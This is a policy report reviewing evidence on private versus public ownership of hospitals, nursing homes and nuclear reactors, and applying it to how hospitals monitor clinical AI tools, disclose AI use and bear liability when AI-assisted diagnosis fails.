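*Outsourcing health-care services to the private sector and treatable mortality rates* (Goodair and Reeves, 2022) examines a different kind of privatisation, in which a public health service pays private companies to treat its patients. Goodair and Reeves collected 645,674 payments by 173 local NHS purchasing bodies in England between 2013 and 2020, and compared each area with itself over time. When the share of spending going to for-profit companies rose by one percentage point, deaths from treatable causes were 0.38% higher the next year (confidence interval 0.22% to 0.55%). That is about 0.29 more deaths per 100,000 people, from a base of roughly 76. They attributed 557 deaths to the growth in outsourcing between 2014 and 2019, with a plausible range of 153 to 961.

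Two checks support a link between the extra deaths and medical care. Deaths that depend more on public health than on treatment did not rise with outsourcing. Spending on health-care companies predicted more deaths, but spending on other outside firms, such as IT suppliers, did not.

The main concern is that areas with already struggling hospitals might both send more patients to private companies and have more deaths. Cuts to public funding could cause both, but a later paper, *‘Two sides of the same coin’?*, found no link between an area's funding and how much it outsourced. *Value-based care as a solution to resolve the open debate* criticizes the 2022 study for having no data on how ill patients were or which services the companies provided. It cites a Spanish study in which heart-bypass patients were less likely to die in outsourced hospitals than in publicly managed ones.

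The private companies may not have given worse care themselves. Goodair and Reeves cite research that found no substantial difference in deaths after surgery between private and public hospitals in England. If companies take the easier patients, NHS hospitals are left with the harder ones and no extra staff, so deaths could rise there. A comparison of the two types of hospital would then attribute the extra deaths to public hospitals, even though the companies' selection of patients led to them.

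*The effect of health-care privatisation on the quality of care* (Goodair and Reeves, 2024) reviewed the wider evidence, and only 13 of 322 records met its criteria. Eight studies followed hospitals or practices through privatisation or outsourcing, and five compared areas or institutions with different amounts of it. Staffing usually fell, though not the number of doctors. Goodair and Reeves concluded that privatisation had almost never improved quality, with some exceptions, such as Croatian family doctors who gave more precise appointment times after privatisation.

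There are only thirteen studies, and Reeves co-wrote two of the five comparisons. More seriously, none of the eight studies of privatised providers measured patients' health, so they could not show whether having fewer nurses harmed them.

### Public hospitals that became private

Duggan, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Privatization*, supply some of that missing evidence by comparing 258 American public hospitals that passed to private operators between 2000 and 2018 with public hospitals that did not. Of the studies here, theirs most directly addresses state against private ownership. They estimate that by the end of the period the privatisations were causing about 920 extra deaths a year, or between three and four per hospital, while saving local governments $694 million a year.

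The saving comes to about $750,000 per extra death. At $150,000 per QALY, the top of ICER's range, the saving would equal the value of the life lost if each person who died had lost five QALYs. Many of the patients were over 65, so the savings and the harm are closer in value than the death count suggests. This comparison also leaves out the private operators' own gains. But local governments kept the savings while patients bore the harm, as Hart, Shleifer and Vishny had worried.

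Duggan and colleagues explain in an earlier draft where the money came from. The hospitals had been losing about 4% of their revenue, and private operators raised revenue per patient by about 6%. They also employed fewer people per patient and treated 15% fewer Medicaid patients. Other hospitals did not take in all of these patients. Total Medicaid admissions fell by 12% in areas with more concentrated hospital markets than average, and did not fall detectably in other areas.

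Governments tend to sell hospitals that are in trouble, so a loss-making hospital might have deteriorated even without a sale. However, Duggan and colleagues found that the privatised hospitals had not been diverging from the others before the change. They can't rule out that some would have closed if they had stayed public, which could also have led to deaths. SIEPR's *When public hospitals go private, low-income patients lose*, a Stanford summary of the early results, reports no effect on nursing staff, while one of the studies in Goodair and Reeves' review found fewer nurses after privatisation, especially the best qualified.

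### Veterans in ambulances

The best evidence in favour of public hospitals comes from older American veterans, who can use either a VA hospital or a private one that Medicare pays. A simple comparison would be unfair to the VA because its patients are sicker on average, as NBER's *VA Hospital Care Improves Health and Lowers Cost* (2022) points out. *Is There a VA Advantage?*, by Chan, Card and Taylor, therefore uses differences between ambulance companies. Some companies take patients to the VA more often than others do, and which company answers a call is close to random because patients don't choose it.

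Veterans who went to the VA because of which ambulance picked them up were 46% less likely to die within 28 days, a difference of 4.5 percentage points. That implies a death rate of about 5% instead of nearly 10%. Their care also cost 21% less. A companion study in the *BMJ* of 583,248 veterans, 15.8% of whom went to VA hospitals, also found a substantially lower risk of death there, according to McKnight's Senior Living.

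This effect is very large. The estimate assumes that the ambulance company is linked to survival only through the hospital it chooses, but a company that takes more people to the VA might also have better paramedics. The result also applies only to emergency patients over 65 whose hospital depended on which ambulance company came, and may not hold for planned care.

Even if the estimate is right, state ownership may not be the cause. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Study suggests veterans are more likely to survive after receiving emergency care* (2022) reports that Chan and his colleagues point to the VA's shared electronic records, emphasis on primary care, low charges to patients and salaried doctors. The VA also insures and treats many of these patients for decades. A private non-profit that combines insurance, hospitals and records, as Kaiser Permanente does, might achieve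 some of the same benefits, and a county-owned hospital without those features might not.

### Reactors in a competitive market

Outside health care, Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, studied what happened after utilities sold about half of America's commercial nuclear reactors to independent power producers. Some policymakers had warned that the new owners would neglect safety. Using several measures of safety, Hausman compared the sold reactors with those that kept their owners and found that safety improved after the sales while the reactors generated more electricity.

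The sellers were mostly private companies already, since "public utility" in the United States usually means a company that serves the public at prices a regulator sets. The sales mainly changed how owners made money, so they show the effect of stronger profit incentives, not of a state selling an asset. Ownership and price rules also changed together, and some buyers ran many reactors and may have been more experienced. Serious accidents are so rare that no study of this size could detect a change in them, so researchers have to count lesser events.

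Costly shutdowns probably explain much of the result. Under the old rules, regulators set prices to cover a utility's costs, so it lost relatively little when a reactor stopped. After a sale, the owner earned only what it could sell. A 1,000-megawatt reactor selling power at, say, $40 per megawatt-hour loses

1,000 × 24 × $40 = $960,000

for every day it stands idle. Many of the faults that endanger people also stop the reactor, so an owner who wants to avoid the loss will maintain the equipment. In the 2011 version of her paper, Hausman describes supporters of the sales making this argument before the results were in.

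The owners also faced a strong regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which keeps its own inspectors at every plant and can order a reactor to shut down. Poor safety can therefore lead to the same loss as a breakdown. The incentive to run safely is weaker when electricity is cheap or a plant is close to retirement. In an article for LSE (2014), Hausman noted that some ageing plants might struggle to make money, and thought the regulator could become particularly important.

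A nursing home differs on almost every point. If a home has too few assistants and a resident falls, the home usually keeps its income. The resident may be confused and unable to complain. Families have trouble judging quality, and Gupta and colleagues cite research in which official star ratings had little or no effect on which home people chose.

| | Nuclear reactor | Nursing home | Hospital checking its AI |
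|---|---|---|---|
| What a fault costs the owner | Often a shutdown, with heavy losses each day | Little, unless someone sues or complains | Usually nothing until someone finds it |
| Who is likely to notice | Control-room staff and resident inspectors | Residents and families, if they can | Data staff, if there are any |
| Can customers leave? | Yes, electricity buyers can switch at once | Rarely, since most people use a nearby home | Rarely, since patients may not know about the tool |
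| Outside inspection | Constant, with power to shut the reactor | Periodic inspections and public ratings | Little once the tool is in use |

### Where private owners did worse

Private owners tended to do worse under three conditions: the payer paid much the same for good and bad care, patients had few alternatives, and safety depended on staff whom the owner could cut without losing income. The nursing homes with the most Medicare money are an example of the first, the concentrated hospital markets in the Duggan study of the second, and falls and infections in private-equity hospitals of the third. Debt made matters worse in nursing homes because interest payments left less money for other spending.

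Private owners did as well as public ones or better where a fault quickly cost them money, where competitors were close by, or where an inspector could stop the business. Nuclear reactors are the clearest case. Nursing time rose in competitive markets, and primary care patients, who can usually change practice, came to no measurable harm. But nobody has tested these conditions against each other, and reactors differ from care homes in many other ways. Competition also doesn't reliably protect quality, which fell at some NHS hospitals with more rivals.

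Private ownership was sometimes safer. Public power plants broke clean-air rules slightly more often than private ones, and Spain's outsourced hospitals did better in bypass surgery. The studies of privatised American hospitals and the VA suggest that public ownership is safer, and they are stronger evidence on this question because both compare state hospitals with private ones and measure deaths.

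### What carries over to AI

Checks on AI look more like care-home staffing than reactor maintenance, because a hospital that stops reviewing its sepsis alerts keeps its income. A new owner who needs to cut costs would therefore find it easy to cut the staff who do these reviews. Hospital cleaning is also routine work that patients depend on and rarely notice. One study in Goodair and Reeves' review found that English hospitals with outsourced cleaning spent less on it and had more bacterial infections.

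A sale may also make an AI tool less accurate, even if the new owner doesn't change the software. The mix of patients changed at both private-equity and privatised hospitals, and such changes are a common cause of drift. The hospital would then need to retest its models just when it is most likely to be losing staff. A hospital that transfers its sickest patients elsewhere may also never learn whether its software was right about them. A regulator that has to approve a sale could require the buyer to retest every clinical model within a few months.

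Reports of harm need the same caution. In Canada, claims for some staff injuries fell after hospitals outsourced cleaning and catering, but interviews suggested that the contractors' workers were less likely to report injuries. Fewer reported AI incidents after a sale could likewise mean that staff had stopped reporting them.

The sizes of these effects do not apply to AI, so a 25% rise in falls and infections cannot be used to estimate how many more AI faults a hospital would miss. A change of owner alters staffing, debt and patients together, so a regulator cannot use these studies to predict what would happen if a buyer kept the data team and cut something else. An owner who cuts nurses may also install more monitoring software to replace them, and if it works, some patients could even be safer than before. Private-equity hospitals reported more AI use than other for-profit hospitals,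 but the difference was not statistically significant.

An owner's general record is also a weak guide to how it will handle a particular technology. The VA did very well in the ambulance study, but its inspector general found no formal process for tracking the risks of generative AI.

Researchers could test this directly by following hospitals through a sale to see whether the new owner checks its models more or less than the old one did. The yearly survey of American hospitals already asks about local evaluation and monitoring, and some of the hospitals in it are sold each year. But so few are sold that it would take several rounds of the survey to tell a real change from chance, and the hospitals would still be reporting on themselves.

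## Who finds out and who pays when AI causes harm

Surveys show only what hospitals choose to report about themselves. The law can force them to disclose more and to pay for faults they should have caught, but how strongly it does so depends on who owns the hospital. Public hospitals generally have to disclose more, but some are harder for patients to sue.

### What outsiders can see

Freedom-of-information laws cover NHS trusts and VA hospitals, and similar state laws cover American county hospitals. In England, the Freedom of Information Act also covers family doctors' practices for information about their NHS work, but it does not cover private hospitals, even when they treat NHS patients.

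Using a private vendor's software makes a public hospital less open. Britain's Freedom of Information Act lets an NHS trust withhold trade secrets and commercially damaging information unless the public interest in releasing them is greater. The matching exemption in the US Freedom of Information Act has no public-interest test, and in 2019 the Supreme Court widened it to cover commercial information that a company customarily keeps private. The results of a hospital's own tests of the software on its patients are usually easier to obtain than the vendor's results, so outsiders can request little from a public hospital that skips local testing.

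People can use a public register to find out which tools to ask about. The UK government requires its departments, and public bodies that deal directly with the public, to publish a record of each significant algorithmic tool they use. The House of Commons Public Accounts Committee (2025) found in *Use of AI in Government* that the register held only 33 records in January 2025, about a year after ministers made publishing them compulsory for departments. Individual NHS trusts don't have to contribute, so a patient can't use the register to look up the software that read a scan.

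US federal agencies, including the VA, publish yearly inventories of their AI. In *Agencies Have Begun Implementation but Need to Complete Key Requirements*, the Government Accountability Office (2023), which audits agencies for Congress, found gaps or errors in 15 of 20 agencies' inventories. The 20 agencies had listed about 1,200 current and planned uses. Agencies have published fuller lists since then, but even a complete entry gives a system's purpose and safeguards, but not its error rate. No law requires private hospitals to publish a comparable list.

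From January 2025, a US rule required vendors of federally certified record systems, which serve hospitals of every kind, to give customers 31 facts about each predictive model they supplied, such as the data behind it, its intended use and any outside validation. Hospital staff could read these facts but patients could not. In December 2025 the office that issued the rule proposed removing the requirement, as part of a deregulatory rule known as HTI-5. Removing it would matter most to government and non-profit hospitals, which rely on their record vendor's models far more than for-profit hospitals do.

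### Duties that depend on the owner

The EU AI Act gives deployers two duties that vary with ownership. Public bodies, and private organisations that provide public services, must assess how a high-risk system will affect people's rights before they first use it. They must set out who might be harmed, how staff will oversee the system and what they will do if it goes wrong. The Act's preamble counts health care as a public service, so a private hospital in Hamburg probably has to do the assessment too. Only public authorities and those acting for them must also register their use of the system in an EU database.

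Both duties apply to a list of uses that includes emergency triage and decisions about who qualifies for public health care. Neither covers software that reads scans, which is high-risk as a medical device rather than as a listed use. Amendments agreed in 2026 postponed the start of the duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The transition is stricter for public owners. Older systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030, while a private hospital can keep an older system outside the rules unless someone changes its design significantly.

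The White House budget office's memorandum M-25-21 of April 2025 covers only federal agencies, so it applies to VA hospitals but not to private ones such as HCA's. It calls AI "high-impact" when its output is the main basis for a decision with significant effects on someone's rights or safety, and it presumes that many medical uses qualify. Agencies had a year to start testing such systems before use, assessing their impact, monitoring them, training staff and offering people a way to appeal. They must stop using a system that doesn't comply. But the agency's own chief AI officer can waive a requirement, and patients cannot sue to enforce the memorandum. Nine months after it was issued, the VA's inspector general found that the department had no process for dealing with generative AI risks.

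Texas comes closer to treating public and private owners alike. Its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since 1 January 2026, requires health care providers to tell patients when they use AI in treatment, though in an emergency they may do so afterwards. Some of the Act's prohibitions, such as the ban on social scoring, bind only government bodies, but its definition of a government body excludes hospital districts and public universities. The Act therefore treats Harris Health, the Houston hospital district that used Epic's weak sepsis score, much like a private hospital. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the Act, so patients cannot sue under it if their provider fails to tell them about the AI.

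### One missed cancer in three hospitals

Suppose a hospital replaces its X-ray scanner and nobody retests the software that checks the images, which now overlooks more small tumours. Four months later, a 60-year-old woman has a chest X-ray. The software marks nothing and the radiologist reports the image as normal. Fourteen months after the X-ray, she learns that she has lung cancer and that it has spread. Wherever this happens, she has to show that the hospital's care fell below an acceptable standard and that an earlier diagnosis would have left her better off.

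If an **NHS trust** took the X-ray, it has a legal duty to tell the patient about a serious safety incident once it recognises one. Private providers in England have the same duty. She would sue the trust, which remains the legal defendant, but a state body called NHS Resolution handles the claim and pays, as University Hospitals of Liverpool Group's *Who are NHS Resolution?* explains. The cover is unlimited, and NHS Resolution's September 2026 guidance confirms that it includes negligence involving AI, even by staff who use AI on NHS patients without approval.

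The guidance says patients are likely to sue the NHS body far more often than the developer. It also warns that product liability law may not cover harm that takes years to appear, as harm from a missed cancer can. A trust's contract should therefore let it recover money from the manufacturer, and the trust should record which version of a tool it was using and when it would treat drift as a problem. These records would also help the patient, whose best evidence is that nobody checked the software after the scanner changed. How a court would rule is uncertain, and NHS guidance quoted by Pulse, a magazine for family doctors, describes liability for these products as "complex and largely uncharted".

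State cover depends only partly on who owns the hospital. The state scheme covers a private patient in an NHS hospital only if the trust itself earns the income from the treatment, and companies that treat NHS patients have been able to join the scheme since 2013. A woman who had paid for her X-ray at a private clinic would depend on the insurance of the clinic and its doctors.

If a **VA hospital** took the X-ray, the Federal Tort Claims Act governs her case. She can't sue the VA's doctor personally. She must first file a claim with the department, normally within two years, and can go to court only if the department denies the claim or takes more than six months to decide. A federal judge decides the case without a jury and can't award punitive damages. She can also apply for disability compensation for injuries caused by VA care, without suing.

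The Act protects the government from claims about policy choices, and government lawyers might argue that how often to retest software is such a choice. The protection does not apply where a binding rule prescribes what staff must do, so M-25-21's monitoring requirement could help her even though she can't enforce it directly. If she wins, the money normally comes from the Judgment Fund, a permanent Treasury account, rather than from the hospital's budget.

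In a **for-profit hospital**, she would sue the radiologist, who is often an independent contractor, and probably the hospital as well. A jury can hear the case and, in some states, award punitive damages, although many states cap compensation for pain and suffering. Her lawyers can demand internal emails and test results, which she could not get under freedom-of-information law. If the hospital settles, it will often insist on confidentiality, so later patients don't learn what happened. Private firms also face consumer-protection law. In 2024 the Texas attorney general reached a settlement with Pieces Technologies, whose AI summarises patients' records for hospitals, over its advertising claims about how rarely the product makes mistakes. The hospitals that used the product were not defendants.

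| | NHS trust | VA hospital | For-profit hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defendant | The trust | The United States | Doctor, hospital or both |
| Who decides at trial | Judge | Judge | Usually a jury |
| Who pays | State scheme funded by its members | US Treasury | Insurer or the company itself |
| Can outsiders request records? | Yes, with exemptions | Yes, with exemptions | No, except through a lawsuit |

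An American county hospital could be worse for her than any of these, because state law decides when a patient can sue it and for how much. In Texas, a local public hospital is liable only in limited circumstances, such as when the use of physical property causes an injury, and for no more than $100,000 per person. The Texas Supreme Court held in 1994 that the information in a patient's medical record is not physical property. A wrong software reading seems much closer to information than to physical property, so she would probably get nothing.

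### How much of the cost comes back to the hospital

Supporters of private ownership might say that lawsuits give private hospitals, but not public ones, a reason to monitor their AI. The argument depends on how many injured patients sue. Localio and colleagues matched New York hospital records with malpractice claims in *Relation between Malpractice Claims and Adverse Events Due to Negligence* (1991), and estimated that only about 1.5% of patients injured by negligence had filed a claim.

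Suppose that monitoring costs a hospital $100,000 a year and prevents ten harmful misses, each worth $400,000 in compensation if the patient sues. That is $4 million of harm. If 1.5% of patients sue and all of them win, the expected bill is

10 × 0.015 × $400,000 = $60,000.

The hospital saves that much only if it pays its own claims, as a large self-insured chain does. An NHS trust instead pays a yearly contribution that partly reflects its past claims. The example assumes that the trust ends up paying a fifth of each award through these contributions.

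| Hospital (invented figures) | Share of awards it pays | Yearly saving from monitoring | Share of patients who must sue before monitoring pays for itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-insured private chain | 100% | $60,000 | 2.5% |
| NHS trust | 20% | $12,000 | 12.5% |
| VA hospital | 0% | $0 | No share is enough |

The private chain has the strongest incentive to monitor its software, but at this claim rate it still saves money by not monitoring. Patients may be even less likely to sue over AI, because many don't know that a hospital used it. The public hospitals have other reasons to monitor, since the VA may have to treat the cancer it missed and an inspector may report it. But lawsuits give private owners little reason to check their software, and the VA almost none.

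### When the state inspects itself

Inspectors could fill this gap if they were equally strict with every owner. *When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2016) presents in full the research behind the earlier evidence that public power plants, hospitals and water utilities break environmental rules more often than private ones.

Konisky and Teodoro argue that most theories of regulation assume a profit-seeking firm that weighs the cost of obeying against the cost of a fine. A public body pays its fines with public money. It may also have to raise taxes or charges to comply, which voters dislike, and it can complain to politicians who have influence over the regulator. Konisky and Teodoro therefore expected public bodies to break more rules than private firms and to be punished more lightly.

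The study tested this by comparing public with private operators, adjusting for other differences such as size. It used Clean Air Act records from 2000 to 2011 for more than 3,000 power plants and 1,000 hospitals, and Safe Drinking Water Act records from 2010 to 2013 for more than 4,200 water utilities.

| Public operators compared with private ones | Difference |
|---|---|
| Clean-air rules: any violation | 9% more likely |
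| Clean-air rules: high-priority violation | 20% more likely |
| Drinking water: health violations | 14% more |
| Drinking water: monitoring violation | 29% more likely |
| Clean-air violators: any punitive sanction | 1% less likely |
| Clean-air violators: fine | 20% less likely |
| Drinking-water violators: formal enforcement action | 3% less likely |

Regulators took formal action against public violators almost as often as against private ones, but there was a large gap in fines. An inspector of AI tools who relied on fines would probably repeat this pattern. However, an order to stop using a tool until the hospital has retested it affects a public hospital about as much as a private one. Publishing the inspector's findings also works without fines.

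The study can't show that selling a public facility would improve its compliance, because it compares different facilities and doesn't follow any through a sale. The hospitals' violations were for air pollution, and a hospital may take patient care more seriously than its emissions. English health inspectors do prosecute public hospitals. In February 2025 a court fined Nottingham University Hospitals NHS Trust £1.6 million over failures in the care of three babies who died, and their mothers. The money came from the budget that pays for other patients' treatment.

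Lawmakers have written some of this leniency into AI rules. The EU AI Act lets each member state decide whether and how much its authorities may fine public bodies. An EU country could fine a private hospital for skipping the rights assessment but not a public one for the same failure.

### Britain's National Commission

In the UK, the medical device regulator is part of the government that owns the hospitals. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) is an executive agency of the Department of Health and Social Care, which is responsible for the NHS in England. In September 2025 the MHRA set up an independent National Commission to advise on new rules for AI in health care. The commission's remit included how to distribute legal liability for harm, according to Quarterly Medical Law Review's *National Commission calls for evidence on the regulation of AI in healthcare*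 (2026).

MHRA (2026) summarises 761 responses. Respondents agreed that responsibility should be shared but disagreed about who should pay. Some wanted the clinician who used the system to be liable, others the hospital that deployed it, and others the manufacturer. According to the minutes of the National AI Commission's second meeting, the commissioners thought unclear liability was a significant obstacle to adoption.

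The Commission published 44 recommendations on 10 September 2026. Under these proposals, described in MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026), new models would first be used under close supervision, and devices would be monitored throughout their working lives. The public could search for safety information on a particular device, including adverse incidents, and patients would be told when AI is used in their care. The MHRA would also get stronger enforcement powers. The government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October, according to MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations* (2026).

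The recommendations of the National Commission into the Regulation of AI mostly treat NHS and private hospitals alike. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* sets out the same expectations for all "healthcare providers". Contracts between manufacturers and providers should state which risks each side will control, so that front-line staff don't carry the whole burden after installation. Providers would assess their readiness with a government toolkit and share their methods with one another. In *AI in healthcare*, IHPN, the association of independent providers, welcomes its representation on the Commission. Its members report the same shortages of money and skills as small NHS trusts.

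Some differences between public and private care remain even where the rules are the same. The Commission wants the health department to bring organisations together to ensure that patients can get redress for poor care involving AI. NHS patients already have a state scheme covering their claims, so this could matter more to people who pay for private treatment, but only if private providers take part. Healthcare Management's *'L-plate' style staged authorisations recommended for AI healthcare* quotes Sarah Townley of Medical Protection, which indemnifies doctors. She welcomed the Commission's warning that clinicians could become a "liability sink" for faults they can't control, but was disappointed that it didn't specifically recommend changes to product liability law. Her organisation would benefit if manufacturers paid more of the cost, though NHS Resolution's doubts about delayed harm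 point to the same gap in the law.

The proposed fines apply to manufacturers that break the law. In the invented case above, the manufacturer may have done nothing wrong, because the hospital changed its scanner and didn't retest the software. Hospital inspectors would have to deal with that failure, and they would face the problem that Konisky and Teodoro describe.

HTN reports that the MHRA has confirmed it does not regulate note-taking products as medical devices if they only transcribe, summarise, draft letters or suggest codes for a clinician to review. NHS England had said in 2025 that summarising probably would make them devices. Their safety now depends more on the deployer, and the state can still give orders to its own hospitals. According to Browne Jacobson's *AI in the healthcare sphere*, it has told NHS bodies to stop dealing with suppliers that don't meet its standards, but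 private hospitals can ignore this instruction for their own patients. HSSIB's *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations* (2026) reports that the national patient-safety investigator has also begun an inquiry into these tools in hospitals.

The government has accepted the recommendations but has barely started to carry them out. Healthcare Today's *Government accepts doctor-led AI use in healthcare recommendations in full* (2026) reports that the MHRA promised draft guidance on changes to AI devices by December 2026 and a consultation on classifying them next year. The agency is also starting to test ways to monitor devices after installation, working with developers and hospitals. Until hospitals do that monitoring, a searchable list of incidents will contain only the faults that somebody noticed, so the woman with the missed cancer would find nothing on it about the software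 that read her X-ray.
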